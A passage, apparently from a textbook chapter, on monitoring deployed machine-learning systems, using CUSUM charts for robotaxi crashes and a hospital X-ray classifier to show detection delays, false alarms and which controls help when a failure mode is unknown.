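| 4 | At least 16 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 9 |
| 7 | At least 128 weeks | 6 weeks | 14 |
| 10 | At least 1,024 weeks | 8 weeks | 19 |

With these settings, the monitor would often miss a smaller change. If crashes rose by 20%, to 3 a week, the rate would still be below the allowance of 3.6, so S would keep falling back to zero. With a lower allowance, the monitor would detect the rise eventually, but with more false alarms or a longer delay.

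Rare failures take longer to detect. If an update raised Waymo's serious crashes from about 0.2 to 1 a month, a monitor set to give at most about one false alarm every five years would need roughly five months to detect the increase. By then the fleet would have had about five serious crashes instead of about one.

Monitoring many subgroups brings back the problem of false findings. Forty charts with h = 7 could raise a false alarm as often as every three weeks, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop investigating alarms. In a hospital, the delay also includes the time it takes to learn the right diagnosis, which may never be known. The hospital can meanwhile monitor the share of high scores, which might reveal a new scanner or a change in the patients. But that share can stay the same even when the classifier flags the wrong people.

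### When nobody knows the failure mode

The robotaxi that doesn't recognise people carrying large mirrors is a useful test of these controls. Suppose nobody at the company has thought of mirrors.

| Control | Does it help with the mirrors? |
|---|---|
| Narrower operating conditions | No, unless the cars happen to avoid the places where people carry mirrors |
| Warnings and staff training | No, because nobody knows what to warn about |
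| Human review | No, because the car is not unsure and doesn't ask |
| Independent fallback | Only if it detects people in a different way and mirrors don't confuse it too |
| Lower speed | Yes, the car still hits the person but does less damage |
| Staged release | It limits how many people the car hits, but may not reveal the failure |
| CUSUM | Only after several such crashes, and only if they raise the total noticeably |
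| Withdrawal | Only after someone has noticed the failure |

If one such crash happens per 100,000 trips, a first stage of 10,000 trips has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, so the company will probably move to the next stage without fixing it. Later stages are more likely to reveal it, but each also exposes more people to the risk of a crash.

Monitoring can also fail completely if nobody counts the relevant event. A CUSUM of crashes would have stayed flat while Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. Police, schools and passengers need a way to report events that the company hasn't thought of counting, and someone at the company has to read what they send.

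In the hospital, the maximum wait is one of the few controls that work against a shortcut nobody has discovered. It protects a patient whose collapsed lung gets a low score, whether the cause is a drain, the scanner or something else. But it works by making the hospital rely less on the classifier. A classifier whose misses do almost no harm because a radiologist reads every X-ray within minutes also has almost no benefit.
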